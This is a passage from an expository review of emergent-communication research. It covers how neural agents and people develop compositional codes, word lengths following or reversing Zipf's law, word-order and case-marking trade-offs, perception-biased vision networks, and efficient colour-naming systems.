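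Galke and Raviv blame the measure, topographic similarity, for the missing correlation between compositionality and generalization, and think there was probably never a mismatch between people and networks. That goes too far, because Chaabouni and colleagues also found no correlation with their other two measures, and the correlation with Conklin and Smith's own measures faded late in training.

### The same ten languages for networks

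In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) avoided the problem of judging invented codes by giving networks the ten languages from the human study. They trained 100 small recurrent networks on each language for 100 rounds, using the same kinds of exposure, guessing and typing tasks as that study. They also tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, without training it on the languages. Its prompt listed the 23 scenes with their labels, then one unlabelled scene for the model to label.

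The table shows how closely the recurrent networks reproduced the labels they had studied, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the gain when a language is one standard deviation more structured.

| Round | Average similarity to the correct label | Gain from more structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 0.830 | 0.094 |
| 70 | 0.936 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.965 | 0.005 |

Structure speeds up memorising, but a network with enough time learns the irregular labels as well. People in the original study still got a third of the labels wrong at the end, against 14% for the recurrent networks and 7% for GPT-3.5. The people had far less practice than the networks, and were probably still at the stage where structure makes a large difference.

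With new scenes, the advantage of structure grew during training instead of fading. These are labels that a person, a recurrent network and GPT-3.5 made up for the same new scenes:

| Structure of the language | Person | Recurrent network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | kokoke | seefe | tik-tik |
| Middle | powi | powu-u-u | powee |
| Fairly high | muif-i | muif-a | muif-i |
| High | smut-tkk | smut-tk | smut-ttk |

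The more structured the language, the more the networks agreed with each other and with people. All three kinds of learner also scored higher on systematic generalisation, which is the correlation between how much a new scene differs from the familiar ones and how much its label differs from theirs. Part of that increase comes from the measure itself, because an unstructured language has no correct label for a new scene, and a learner who follows its style will get a low score. Raviv and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling the scores for each language, but still advised caution. The agreement between learners is better evidence that structure helps.

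Only the four languages in the middle of the structure range use some labels for more than one scene. One, for instance, has a marker for diagonal movement that doesn't specify which diagonal. The recurrent networks often did better on these four languages early on, perhaps because there was less to learn. The networks also received shape and direction as separate numbers, while people had to pick them out of videos that each had their own irrelevant fill pattern.

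Galke and colleagues extend their conclusion to real languages. In data from another team, they found that language models were much worse at inflecting invented words in more irregular languages (a correlation of −0.96). They expect networks to have more difficulty with the languages of small communities, which tend to be less regular. *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn* reports the opposite tendency, which makes this prediction doubtful.

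Results from both people and neural networks now show that new learners pick up a structured language faster and extend it more predictably. But none of the networks in the 2024 study had to invent a language or use one with a partner. For a pair that develops its own language, the evidence still suggests that a varied world and moderate regularity are enough.

### What the measures still miss

Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three miniature languages to show how far the measures can disagree. Each names 16 objects without ambiguity.

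| Design of the language | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position is about one feature, but one feature takes two positions | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Each position is mostly about one feature | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Each symbol has one meaning wherever it stands | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

Topographic similarity doesn't distinguish between the last two, although they work differently. Across all the languages the agents invented, its correlation with positional disentanglement was only 0.08. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement also fell as the number of possible messages grew, so scores from experiments with different channels aren't directly comparable. Comparing each score with that of a perfect code, as *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* does, helps with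 part of this problem.

Many researchers now report several measures. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports Conklin and Smith's measures alongside topographic similarity, and *CtD* (2026) uses five measures, some of which match messages to phrases in a human language. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) adds a version of topographic similarity for languages that fuse two features into one form. The usual measures don't capture this fusion directly.

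Most of these measures need a list of features and test whether symbols in the messages name them. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that human languages also have expressions that act on other expressions. In *not red* or *almost red*, the first word changes what *red* contributes instead of naming another feature of the object. Agents don't need such words in a game where objects are just lists of features, and a code with a perfect score may have none.

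## How does the cost of speaking shape words and grammar?

So far, no agent in these experiments has been penalized for sending a long message, but people spend time and muscular effort when they speak. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued in 1949 that this time and effort shape vocabularies. He had noticed that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. Linguists call this Zipf's law of abbreviation, which is separate from his law about how often words occur. The pattern holds in every human language that researchers have checked. Zipf explained it by least effort, because speakers save the most by shortening the words they say most, as English speakers did when they cut *telephone* to *phone*. They can't shorten everything, though, because listeners have to tell the words apart.

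The law alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because random typing produces it too. If a monkey hits five keys at random, one of which is the space bar, it types any particular one-letter word with a probability of 1/25 and any particular two-letter word with a probability of 1/125. Short words are more frequent, although the monkey isn't saving any effort. A better test is to change the penalty for long words and see whether the words change. Neural agents suit this test well because they face no such penalty unless an experimenter adds one.

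### Senders that use almost every symbol allowed

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had a sender name 1,000 abstract inputs for a receiver, which had to identify each input from the message. The inputs came up as unevenly as words do in human language, with the most common making up 13% of the rounds and the rarest appearing a thousandth as often. A message could have up to 30 symbols, including the stop symbol.

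To see how short the messages could have been, take an alphabet of two letters and a stop symbol that ends each message. It allows one message of length one (the stop symbol alone), two of length two and four of length three. An alphabet of $a$ symbols, including the stop symbol, allows $(a-1)^{l-1}$ messages of length $l$. With 40 symbols, there are 1, 39 and 1,521 messages of these lengths. The shortest possible code assigns the stop symbol alone to the most common input, the 39 two-symbol messages to the next most common, and three-symbol messages to the remaining 960 inputs.

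The table compares this code with three others. All lengths are averages weighted by how often each input or word occurs.

| Code | Alphabet of 5 | Alphabet of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 3.55 | 2.29 |
| Random typing | 7.56 | 21.30 |
| Trained agents | 26.98 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 most common English words | – | 3.68 |

The trained agents used nearly the longest messages they could, and they gave the longest ones to the most common inputs, which is the reverse of Zipf's law. An earlier survey of human and animal communication found no system significantly reversed in this way.

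The counts above help explain the result. Only 1,561 messages have three symbols or fewer, and the agents need 1,000 of them. A sender trying messages at random will often pick one that already stands for something else, and many of the short messages differ in a single symbol. At length 30 there are about $10^{46}$ messages, so two inputs will practically never get the same one by accident, and any two messages usually differ in many places. Since the reward doesn't depend on length, the sender gains nothing by using shorter messages, which are easier to confuse.

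Chaabouni and colleagues examined both agents before training to see which one caused the long messages. Untrained senders had no bias towards length, since their messages were as long as random typing. The researchers then fed several codes to untrained receivers and measured how far apart the receivers' internal vectors were for different messages. The vectors were furthest apart for the long messages that trained agents had invented, and much closer together for words from human languages. The pressure towards length therefore came from the receiver. This doesn't explain why the most common inputs got the longest messages. Perhaps their messages lengthened most because the agents practised them most.

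People can behave similarly. Chaabouni and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues (2017) in which participants using an artificial language preferred longer words when length took no extra effort, because longer words were easier for the listener to tell apart.

When the researchers penalized the sender by a fixed amount for every symbol, Zipf's law appeared. With 40 symbols and a penalty of 0.5, the average message length fell from 29.40 to 7.22. But the agents learned to communicate in fewer runs, and that number fell further as the penalty rose. An agent that has not yet found a working code can always reduce its penalty by saying less.

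### A lazy sender and an impatient receiver

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, found that most symbols in a long message had no effect on the receiver's answer. They tested this by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols, but only about 3.3, at the very end, made a difference. The ordinary receiver answers only after reading the whole message, and the last symbols probably affect its running memory most. If one counts only the symbols that affected the answer, the code already followed Zipf's law.

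Their remedy changed both agents. The receiver had to guess after every symbol, which the researchers call impatience, and the sender paid for each symbol a price that rose as the agents got better, which they call laziness. Training made this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log p_k(\text{right input}) \;+\; \alpha\, n, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{accuracy}^{45}}{10}$$

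Here $n$ is the length of the message and $p_k$ is the probability that the receiver assigns to the right input after reading $k$ symbols. The first term is small if the receiver identifies the input early. The second term penalizes length. The exponent of 45 keeps this penalty near zero until the agents have almost mastered the game. The penalty per symbol is practically zero at 50% accuracy, 0.0009 at 90%, 0.064 at 99%, and 0.1 at 100%. The agents can therefore try out long messages at first, which the researchers compare to a baby's babbling, and shorten them once they have a code that works.

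The table gives averages over successful runs, with 40 symbols and a limit of 30 per message.

| Code | Average length, all inputs equal | Average length, weighted by frequency | Share of symbols that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 11% |
| Lazy sender, impatient receiver | 5.49 | 3.78 | 60% |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – |
| Shortest possible | 2.96 | 2.29 | 100% |

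The researchers also tested each change separately. With an impatient receiver and an ordinary sender, the informative symbols moved to the front of the message, and common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones, as in Zipf's law. The messages still had about 20 symbols on average. One reason may be that the first term of the formula is an average over all the guesses. Once the receiver knows the answer, extra symbols add more correct guesses and lower the average, so the sender is rewarded for being clear early but not for stopping.

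With a lazy sender and an ordinary receiver, messages stayed close to the maximum length. The ordinary receiver relies on the last symbols, so shortening a message initially makes it fail. Accuracy then drops, which reduces the penalty on message length, and the sender goes back to long messages.

In the 2019 experiment, a fixed penalty on message length was enough to produce Zipf's law with an ordinary receiver, because the penalty stayed in place when the agents started to fail. Rita and colleagues' conclusion that Zipf's law and human-level efficiency need both constraints is therefore too strong for the law itself. But many runs with the fixed penalty never learned. Adding the second constraint produces short messages reliably, and all six runs with both constraints succeeded.

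The nearly exact match with human word lengths (5.49 against 5.46) also depends on the settings. The agents' messages averaged 10.82 symbols with an alphabet of 10 symbols instead of 40, and 4.36 symbols with a length limit of 20 instead of 30. The law held for every alphabet size tested, so it is the more robust result. However, producing a known pattern by penalizing its absence may not explain why people have it.

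The agents never reached the shortest possible code, partly because their messages continued with padding after the receiver had enough information to answer. Rita and colleagues point out that human listeners, too, often recognise a word before it ends.

### Word order and word endings

Effort also matters in grammar. In the English sentence *The chef hugged the referee*, listeners know who did the hugging because the subject comes first, so swapping the nouns would reverse the roles. In Russian, the noun's ending can show that the referee is the one being hugged, so speakers can put the nouns in either order. Linguists call such an ending a case marker.

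Either strict word order or case markers on nouns can show who did what to whom. Using both takes speakers extra effort to give the same information twice, while using neither leaves listeners to guess. Languages with flexible word order, such as Russian, Tamil and Turkish, tend to have rich case marking, and languages with stricter order, such as English and Chinese, tend to have little or none.

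Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger (2017) tested for this trade-off by teaching people a made-up language. Participants watched short videos of one person doing something to another and heard a sentence describing each video. In both versions of the language the verb came last, and a marker followed the object two thirds of the time. For 20 learners the subject always came first, so the marker was redundant. For the other 20 the subject and object came in either order equally often, so a sentence without a marker was ambiguous. After three days, both groups still used the word orders they had heard, but the first group had cut down on markers and used significantly fewer than the second.

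Neural networks did not at first drop redundant grammar to save effort. In a 2019 experiment, chains of agents kept a language with both fixed word order and grammatical markers for generation after generation. The proposed explanation was that the agents lacked the human preference for saving effort.

### Saving effort by saying less

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, built that preference into agents that described routes on a grid. *Up 2 left 3 down 1* meant two steps up, three to the left and one down. In the redundant language, the phrases always came in the order of travel, and each began with a marker for its place in that order, as in *m1 up 2 m2 left 3 m3 down 1*. A speaker could drop all three markers without losing any information.

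The least-effort rule applied when an adult agent taught the next generation by describing routes. For each description, the adult produced three, five or eight versions, depending on the strength of the pressure, and passed on the shortest. The researchers expected the markers to disappear.

The sentences did get shorter, but the agents dropped whole phrases instead of markers. A listener hearing *up 2 left 3* can't know about the last step down. From about the fifth generation, listeners understood less and less. New speakers still accurately reproduced the sentences they had learned, but those sentences were faulty.

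Results were better for a while when the starting language mixed sentences with fixed order and markers, sentences with only fixed order, and sentences with free order and markers. Under medium pressure, the agents moved to fixed order without markers, and within two generations their sentences were as short as they could be while remaining clear. After about five generations, speakers began passing on sentences that were even shorter but wrong, and the language broke down. A transmission bottleneck, which hid half of the examples from each new learner, did not produce a more regular language either.

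The rule compared only lengths, and nobody in the chain had to be understood. In a 2008 study by Kirby and colleagues, chains of human learners who also didn't have to be understood lost most of their words. Lian and colleagues concluded that a speaker's effort has to be weighed against the listener's chance of understanding.

### Learning a language, then using it

The team's next experiment added a listener. *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) closely copied the design of the 2017 human study. Each meaning consisted of an action, the character who does it and the character it is done to, such as chase, Tom and Jerry. Ten characters and eight actions gave 720 meanings. The speaker received the three parts in no particular order, because an ordered list might have biased it towards one word order.

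Both languages put the verb last and marked the object two thirds of the time with the word *mk*:

| Language | Ways to say that Tom chases Jerry |
|---|---|
| Fixed order | *Tom Jerry chase*; *Tom Jerry mk chase* |
| Flexible order | *Tom Jerry chase*; *Tom Jerry mk chase*; *Jerry Tom chase*; *Jerry mk Tom chase* |

The agents first learned one of the languages from correct examples. They then played a reconstruction game in pairs, and training rewarded the speaker according to the probability the listener gave to the right meaning. The setup did not penalize length or favor brevity.

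After the first stage, the speakers used the word orders and markers in much the same proportions as in their examples, which psychologists call probability matching. Listeners of the flexible language understood only 38.7% of sentences about new meanings. The researchers attributed this to the language's ambiguity, but a perfect listener would still score about 83%, because only a third of the sentences lacked a marker and a guess at those would be right half the time. The networks had evidently also not learned to use the marker well with new combinations.

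Communication then changed both languages. In the fixed-order language, the agents kept the order and steadily dropped the markers, and 17 of 20 pairs ended with shorter sentences. In the human study, 14 of 20 people did. In the flexible language, most pairs came to prefer one order, usually with the object first, until it was twice as common as the other. Marker use settled at around 55%, and listeners' success with new meanings rose to 61.5%. Like people, the agents kept more markers where they were useful.

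With the flexible language, however, most people kept both orders and used markers more consistently, whereas most agents leaned towards one order and used somewhat fewer markers. The researchers plotted average sentence length against how unsure an informed listener would be about who did what. Pairs that used shorter sentences generally left the listener less certain. One pair reduced both length and uncertainty by putting the subject first in about three quarters of its sentences and keeping most of the markers for the rarer order. Several people in the original study had found this kind of solution.

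It is odd that these agents dropped a word at all, since they had no penalty for length, and the 2019 agents, which also had none, filled every available position. The difference is probably that the 2019 agents invented their code from nothing, while these agents started with short sentences, and a listener trained on those would not understand padding. Lian and colleagues think that the networks make a language more regular wherever this doesn't hurt communication. But regularity alone doesn't explain why the agents dropped the marker, because always using it would have been just as regular, and the examples included it more often than not.

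Communication also collapsed in most pairs towards the end of training, which the researchers blame on instability in the reinforcement learning method. The human-like pattern describes the agents before the collapse. Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) found the same pattern in *NeLLCom-X*, a new version of the experiment with agents that could both speak and listen. The markers again disappeared faster from the fixed-order language than from the flexible one.

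### Marking the surprising noun

Many languages mark only some of their objects. Spanish speakers say *Pepe ve la película* (Pepe sees the film) but *Pepe ve a la actriz* (Pepe sees the actress), adding *a* because the object is a person. One explanation is efficiency. Actresses often see things and films never do, so the listener needs the marker only for the actress. The other is that people prefer more elaborate forms for unusual situations. Experiments with people gave conflicting results about when the pattern arises. A 2012 study found it in people who had only learned a language, while Smith and Culbertson (2020), with more than 300 participants, found that it depended on using the language with a partner.

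Agents can help here because they have no concept of a person. In *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025), nouns differed only in the roles they played. In the object-marking languages, ten nouns could be either subject or object, and ten could only be objects. A sentence without a marker was ambiguous only if both of its nouns could play both roles.

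Learning alone produced no selective marking. Once the agents communicated, they used fewer markers overall but kept significantly more of them in the ambiguous sentences. This supports Smith and Culbertson and shows that selective marking doesn't require a concept of living things or a preference for elaborate forms.

The effect was small in the version closest to the human experiments. The agents there mainly removed ambiguity by settling on one word order, though people in the same situation had added markers. In the other versions, the researchers started with markers on two thirds of the nouns, because agents in earlier trials that started from half tended to drop the markers completely. The researchers had to discard between a fifth and a quarter of the sentences produced after communication because these no longer fitted the grammar.

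In Lian and colleagues' 2023 work, agents kept their markers mainly in sentences that began with the object. The researchers could not tell whether this was a coincidence or a preference for marking the first noun. Their 2025 study also tested two languages with no initial preference for either order. Agents that could mark objects came to put the object first, and agents that could mark subjects came to put the subject first, which suggests a preference for marking the first noun.

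### Keeping related words together

Word order also affects effort. *She threw out the letter that had arrived on Monday* is easier to follow than *She threw the letter that had arrived on Monday out*, though both use the same words. In the second version, seven words separate *threw* from *out*, and the listener has to wait for *out* to know what happened to the letter. Across languages, speakers tend to choose orders that keep such linked words close together. In languages where the verb comes first, this favours putting short phrases before long ones. In languages where the verb comes last, such as Japanese, it favours putting the long phrase first, so that only the short phrase separates the long one from the verb.

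Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, used the same approach, in which agents learn a language first and then communicate, to test where the preference for keeping linked words close comes from. In their first experiment, the agents settled on one dominant order whatever the lengths of the phrases. With a simpler set of meanings, they put short phrases first. This keeps linked words close when the verb comes first but moves them farther apart when it comes last, so the agents were not minimising the distance between linked words as people do. Adding noise to what the listener heard, or reducing the speaker's capacity, strengthened the tendency to put short phrases first.

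Zhang and colleagues found a consistent preference for short distances when they rewarded the listener for interpreting a sentence while it was still arriving. Rita and colleagues had used a similar method, an "impatient" receiver, to make word lengths more human-like. In both cases, listeners that read the whole message before answering had lacked a pressure that human listeners can't escape. Zhang and colleagues caution that some of their results depended on the type of network.

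### Sounds and word endings

Effort also depends on which sounds come next to each other. Hawaiian, for example, doesn't allow clusters of consonants. Such rules can't develop in most emergent language games, because the agents have enough symbols to use a separate one for every feature. Human languages combine a few dozen meaningless sounds into thousands of meaningful parts.

*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* imposes this limit. Its agents wrote nine-character messages using only eight different characters. In one version of the game, the meanings resembled verb forms, with 42 roots, two tenses and three persons. There were too few characters for each of these 47 values to have its own, so the agents had to build meaningful parts out of several characters each.

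To see whether a pronunciation rule would push the agents towards parts that follow one another, as *play* and *-ed* do in *played*, the researchers added a toy version that penalised the sender for putting two even-numbered or two odd-numbered characters side by side. In *sang*, by contrast, a vowel inside the root marks the past tense, as is often the case in Arabic verbs.

To measure the difference, the researchers repeatedly merged the pairs of characters that most often occurred together, then counted the pieces left in a message. Uninterrupted parts merge easily and leave fewer pieces. With the rule, the number fell from 3.26 to 2.34 in the verb-like game and from 3.82 to 3.53 in a version with three features of 16 values each.

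The researchers suggest that the difficulty of pronouncing some sound sequences may help explain why human languages so often build words by adding parts end to end. But they note that the rule makes any message easier to compress, which is a reason for doubt. It cuts the number of possible messages from $8^9$ (about 134 million) to $8 \times 4^8$ (about 524,000), because each character after the first has only four options. Fewer pieces may therefore reflect a more predictable alternation between odd and even characters, with no change in how the parts of a word fit together. Another reason for doubt is that in the verb-like setting with the rule, only three of the seven successful languages had pieces more closely tied to particular features than single characters were.

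A second result does not depend on the pronunciation rule. Languages often fuse grammatical features, as in the Spanish ending *-amos*, which expresses first person, plural and present tense together. They rarely fuse a root with its grammar, as English does in *went*. To test for fusion, the researchers treated two features as one and measured the change in the code's topographic similarity. Of the three possible pairs, tense and person gave the highest similarity in six of eight runs. If all three pairs had been equally likely to do so, tense and person would have come first in at least six runs about 2% of the time.

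The researchers explain this by the number of forms an agent has to learn. With two tenses and three persons, an agent needs five forms if tense and person are separate and six if they are fused. Fusing tense with the root would raise the number of forms from 44 to 84. The fusion was weak, however. Treating tense and person as one feature in that game left topographic similarity almost unchanged on average. In a game with three two-valued grammatical features, the best fusion raised it by about 0.04.

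## How does perception shape the categories that agents name?

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the agents each object as a list of features, such as colour and shape, which fixed in advance the differences the agents could notice and talk about. Agents that look at pictures have to find differences worth naming, and what they find depends on how they see. Human vision also makes some differences look larger than others, which may partly explain why unrelated languages divide up the world in similar ways.

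### Agreement without concepts

The agents that used a single symbol to pick out one of two photographs also did well with random noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested noise because of what they had found inside the agents. A ready-made vision network turned each photograph into a row of 4,096 numbers, which each agent converted into its own row of numbers. The researchers calculated how alike every pair of test photographs was in the sender's rows, then did the same for the receiver's rows. The correlation between the two sets of results measures how far the agents agree about which photographs resemble each other.

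The agents' correlation with each other averaged 0.98 in the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, but each agent's correlation with the original vision network was only 0.33. The agents had moved towards each other and away from what the photographs showed. In the four failed runs, they stayed closer to the vision network and agreed much less with each other (a correlation of 0.39).

As the sender's representations drifted, photographs of the same concept became less alike. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the vision network to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Photographs of the same concept would have become more alike if the agents had merged all dogs, for example, into one category. That drift might have been harmless, because the two photographs always showed different concepts and the agents had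 no reason to tell one dog from another.

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two inputs, so they replaced the photographs with random numbers. If the symbols stood for concepts such as animals or furniture, the agents' accuracy should have dropped to chance, which was 50%. The researchers also tested a version of the game in which sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two concepts, which should have encouraged the agents to use concepts.

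| Agents trained on | Won with the same photographs | Won with different photographs | Won with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

In another test with pairs of random inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time when the other input became the target. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs, as *the brighter one* does. A sender that named each input by itself, with 100 symbols available, would give two random inputs the same name at least 1% of the time, and far more often if it favoured some symbols.

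Training on different photographs helped a little. Pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals, became slightly more alike to the sender, but only 19 of 100 runs of this version succeeded.

A sender that sees only the target can't describe it by comparing it with other images, but it doesn't have to use concepts either. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents could use messages as hash codes, which are short identifiers computed from raw data. Such a code could pick one image out of 128 without describing anything in it.

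### Networks that favour colour, size or shape

Messages that encode details of a particular picture work less well when the two agents see different pictures of the same thing. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) used 64 kinds of computer-drawn object, which varied in colour, size and shape, with four options for each. The sender might see a tiny red cube against a yellow wall and the receiver a tiny red cube against a green one. The receiver had to pick the target from three pictures. Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, which gave 64 possible messages, as many as there were kinds of object.

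The researchers first trained each agent's vision network to sort pictures into the 64 kinds. Such training normally gives all the credit to the right answer. To make a network favour colour, they gave the right answer, say *tiny red cylinder*, only 40% of the credit and divided the rest equally among the other 15 red objects. The network then treated red objects as similar. They made size-biased and shape-biased networks in the same way, as well as one that favoured all three attributes. Every network still sorted more than 97% of test pictures correctly.

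The ordinary network already had a strong preference for colour, probably because digital images store red, green and blue values separately. Children learning nouns tend to rely on shape instead.

The researchers then froze the vision networks and let the agents invent a language, with 20 runs for each combination. To measure what the messages were about, they calculated how much of the uncertainty about an attribute a message removes:

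$$E(O_a, M) = 1 - \frac{H(O_a \mid M)}{H(O_a)}$$

$H(O_a)$ is the uncertainty about attribute $a$ before reading the message, and $H(O_a \mid M)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means that the message always reveals the attribute. Attributes that the agents' vision favoured scored 0.868 on average, and the others scored 0.468.

The game allowed this bias because agents could neglect an attribute and still win most rounds. With two distractors, a message that gave only the colour would win about 78% of rounds, and one that gave two of the three attributes would win about 95%. The agents won between 91% and 97%. The same pattern appeared with a larger vocabulary and more distractors, though the agents then conveyed more about every attribute.

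| Vision of both agents | Rounds won | Average score over the three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Favours all three attributes | 96.8% | 0.738 |
| Ordinary | 95.9% | 0.676 |
| Favours shape | 93.9% | 0.600 |
| Favours colour | 92.9% | 0.596 |
| Favours size | 91.4% | 0.532 |

The sender's vision mattered more than the receiver's, since the sender chooses what to mention and the receiver can only adapt. Compared with pairs in which both agents had a bias, attribute scores differed by 0.10 on average when only the sender had it and by 0.19 when only the receiver did.

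### How a language changes vision

Ohmer and colleagues also tested whether language shapes perception, by letting the vision networks keep learning during the game. They continued to train the networks on the sorting task too, because people use vision for more than communication.

When an ordinary receiver learned the finished language of a sender that favoured size, the receiver's preference for colour weakened and it became more sensitive to size. The same happened when the sender favoured shape, and also when the two agents developed a language together. Partners with different biases came to perceive the objects more similarly.

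The ordinary agents' vision also improved overall. The correlation between how similar two objects looked to the agent and how many attributes they shared rose from 0.44 to 0.52 for receivers that learned a fixed language, and to 0.54 for receivers that helped invent one. The best partner for an ordinary agent was one that favoured shape, the attribute the ordinary network saw worst. A partner that favoured colour was not significantly better or worse than another ordinary agent.

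This improvement depended on the sorting task. Without sorting, the language still biased the receiver's vision towards the attributes named in the messages, but vision didn't improve overall, because the agents told fewer objects apart in the game than in sorting. Ohmer and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated the influence of language, since people also use vision to move and act.

They then asked which kind of vision would last if agents' success depended on how well they communicated. Only vision that favoured all three attributes would significantly resist newcomers of every other kind. Favouring more attributes might simply make a better network, so the researchers had agents that favoured two attributes play games in which one of the three was irrelevant. In each game, agents whose vision favoured the two relevant attributes formed the only stable population.

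These results come from 64 objects whose three attributes the researchers chose. Colour gives a better comparison with people, because scientists can measure how different two colours look and have recorded colour words in many languages.

### Complexity and accuracy of colour words

In 1969 Berlin and Kay proposed that languages add colour words in a certain order: first words for dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then others. For the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies later named the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, looked for a single principle that could explain both the proposed order and the differences between languages.

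In their model, a speaker who sees a chip has a slightly blurred idea of its colour. This idea, the meaning $m$, gives some probability to the chip's own colour and less to colours that look similar. The speaker picks a word $w$, and the listener uses it to work out which colours the speaker probably has in mind. The complexity of a naming system is the information that its words carry about the speaker's meaning:

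$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w \mid m)\,\log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is how often speakers need to express a meaning, $q(w \mid m)$ is the probability that they use word $w$ for it, and $q(w)$ is how often they use the word overall. If a language has two equally common words with sharp boundaries, the fraction $q(w \mid m)/q(w)$ is always 2 for the word used, so the complexity is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. With four such words, it is 2 bits.

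Accuracy, $I(W;U)$, is the information that the words carry about the colour $u$ itself. The formula is the same with $u$ in place of $m$. Accuracy can't exceed complexity, because a word can reveal the colour only through the speaker's blurred idea of it. A good system keeps this quantity low:

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

Zaslavsky and colleagues call the trade-off between complexity and accuracy the information bottleneck. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, a single word for everything is best. If $\beta$ is extremely large, every colour should have its own word.

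To see how perception affects the categories that agents name, suppose eight equally common hues are arranged in a circle. A speaker who sees one of them gives it a probability of one half and each of its two neighbours a quarter. The table compares five naming systems with sharp boundaries.

| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy | $F$ at $\beta = 1.5$ | $F$ at $\beta = 2$ | $F$ at $\beta = 4$ |
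|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, each for four neighbouring hues | 1 | 0.59 | 0.11 | −0.19 | −1.38 |
| Two words for alternate hues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four words, each for two neighbouring hues | 2 | 1.19 | 0.22 | −0.38 | −2.75 |
| Eight words | 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |

Both two-word systems have a complexity of 1 bit, but the second is useless. The speaker's idea of any hue is divided equally between hues with one name and hues with the other, so the listener learns nothing about the colour from the word. To be useful, a word has to cover colours that look alike. Going from two groups of neighbouring hues to four doubles both complexity and accuracy. Going from four to eight adds 1 bit of complexity but only 0.31 bits of accuracy, because the extra words separate hues that the speaker can hardly tell apart. Of these five systems,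 one word is best at $\beta = 1.5$, four words at $\beta = 2$ and eight at $\beta = 4$.

### How close human languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity and found that the 110 languages and English all came close to it. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ for each language was only slightly above 1, where each additional bit of complexity adds the most accuracy.

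To test whether any reasonable way of dividing up colours would do almost as well, the researchers made 39 altered versions of each language, each time shifting all of its colour boundaries by the same amount around the circle of hues. These shifts can change how well a language does because the colours people can see are not evenly spread. In the test, 93% of the languages did better than all 39 of their altered versions, so languages tend to put their boundaries where human colour vision makes them most useful.

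The best systems also have soft boundaries, so speakers may name the same chip differently, as real speakers do. When the researchers raised $\beta$ gradually, new categories appeared at certain points, in a sequence that captures the main ideas of Berlin and Kay's. An earlier theory, which measured complexity by the number of common colour words, couldn't explain soft boundaries. The same team's *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) found that the earlier theory's predicted systems differed from real ones by 0.47 on average, against 0.18 for the new theory, on a measure where 0 means that two systems are identical.

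The model requires an estimate of how often speakers talk about each colour. To avoid circularity, the researchers made this estimate from the naming data for some languages and tested it on others. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) later applied the theory outside colour and found that a sequence of efficient systems reproduced parts of the order in which languages add names for animals.

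The theory shows that languages are efficient but not how they became so. It also doesn't explain why they all lie near the simple end of the graph, since a very complex system can be just as close to the limit.

### Neural agents and single symbols

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, tested whether neural agents would learn to name colours efficiently without any pressure to do so. The sender saw one of 330 colour chips and sent one of 1,024 symbols, enough for every chip to have its own name. The receiver then had to pick that chip from a pair. The researchers varied how similar the two colours in a pair could be, to reflect the idea that societies with many manufactured goods need finer distinctions. They analysed the 60 runs in which the agents succeeded in at least 95% of rounds.

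The agents' naming systems were as close to the limit as human ones, and their complexities, between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, were within the human range. Finer distinctions led to somewhat more complex systems. To find out whether the agents had no use for more words, the researchers built other naming systems with a standard method for grouping similar colours and tested these systems in the same game.

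| Minimum difference between the two colours | Complexity of the simplest grouping that always won | Complexity of the most successful agents | Rounds the agents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| Medium | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.8% |
| Large | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8% |

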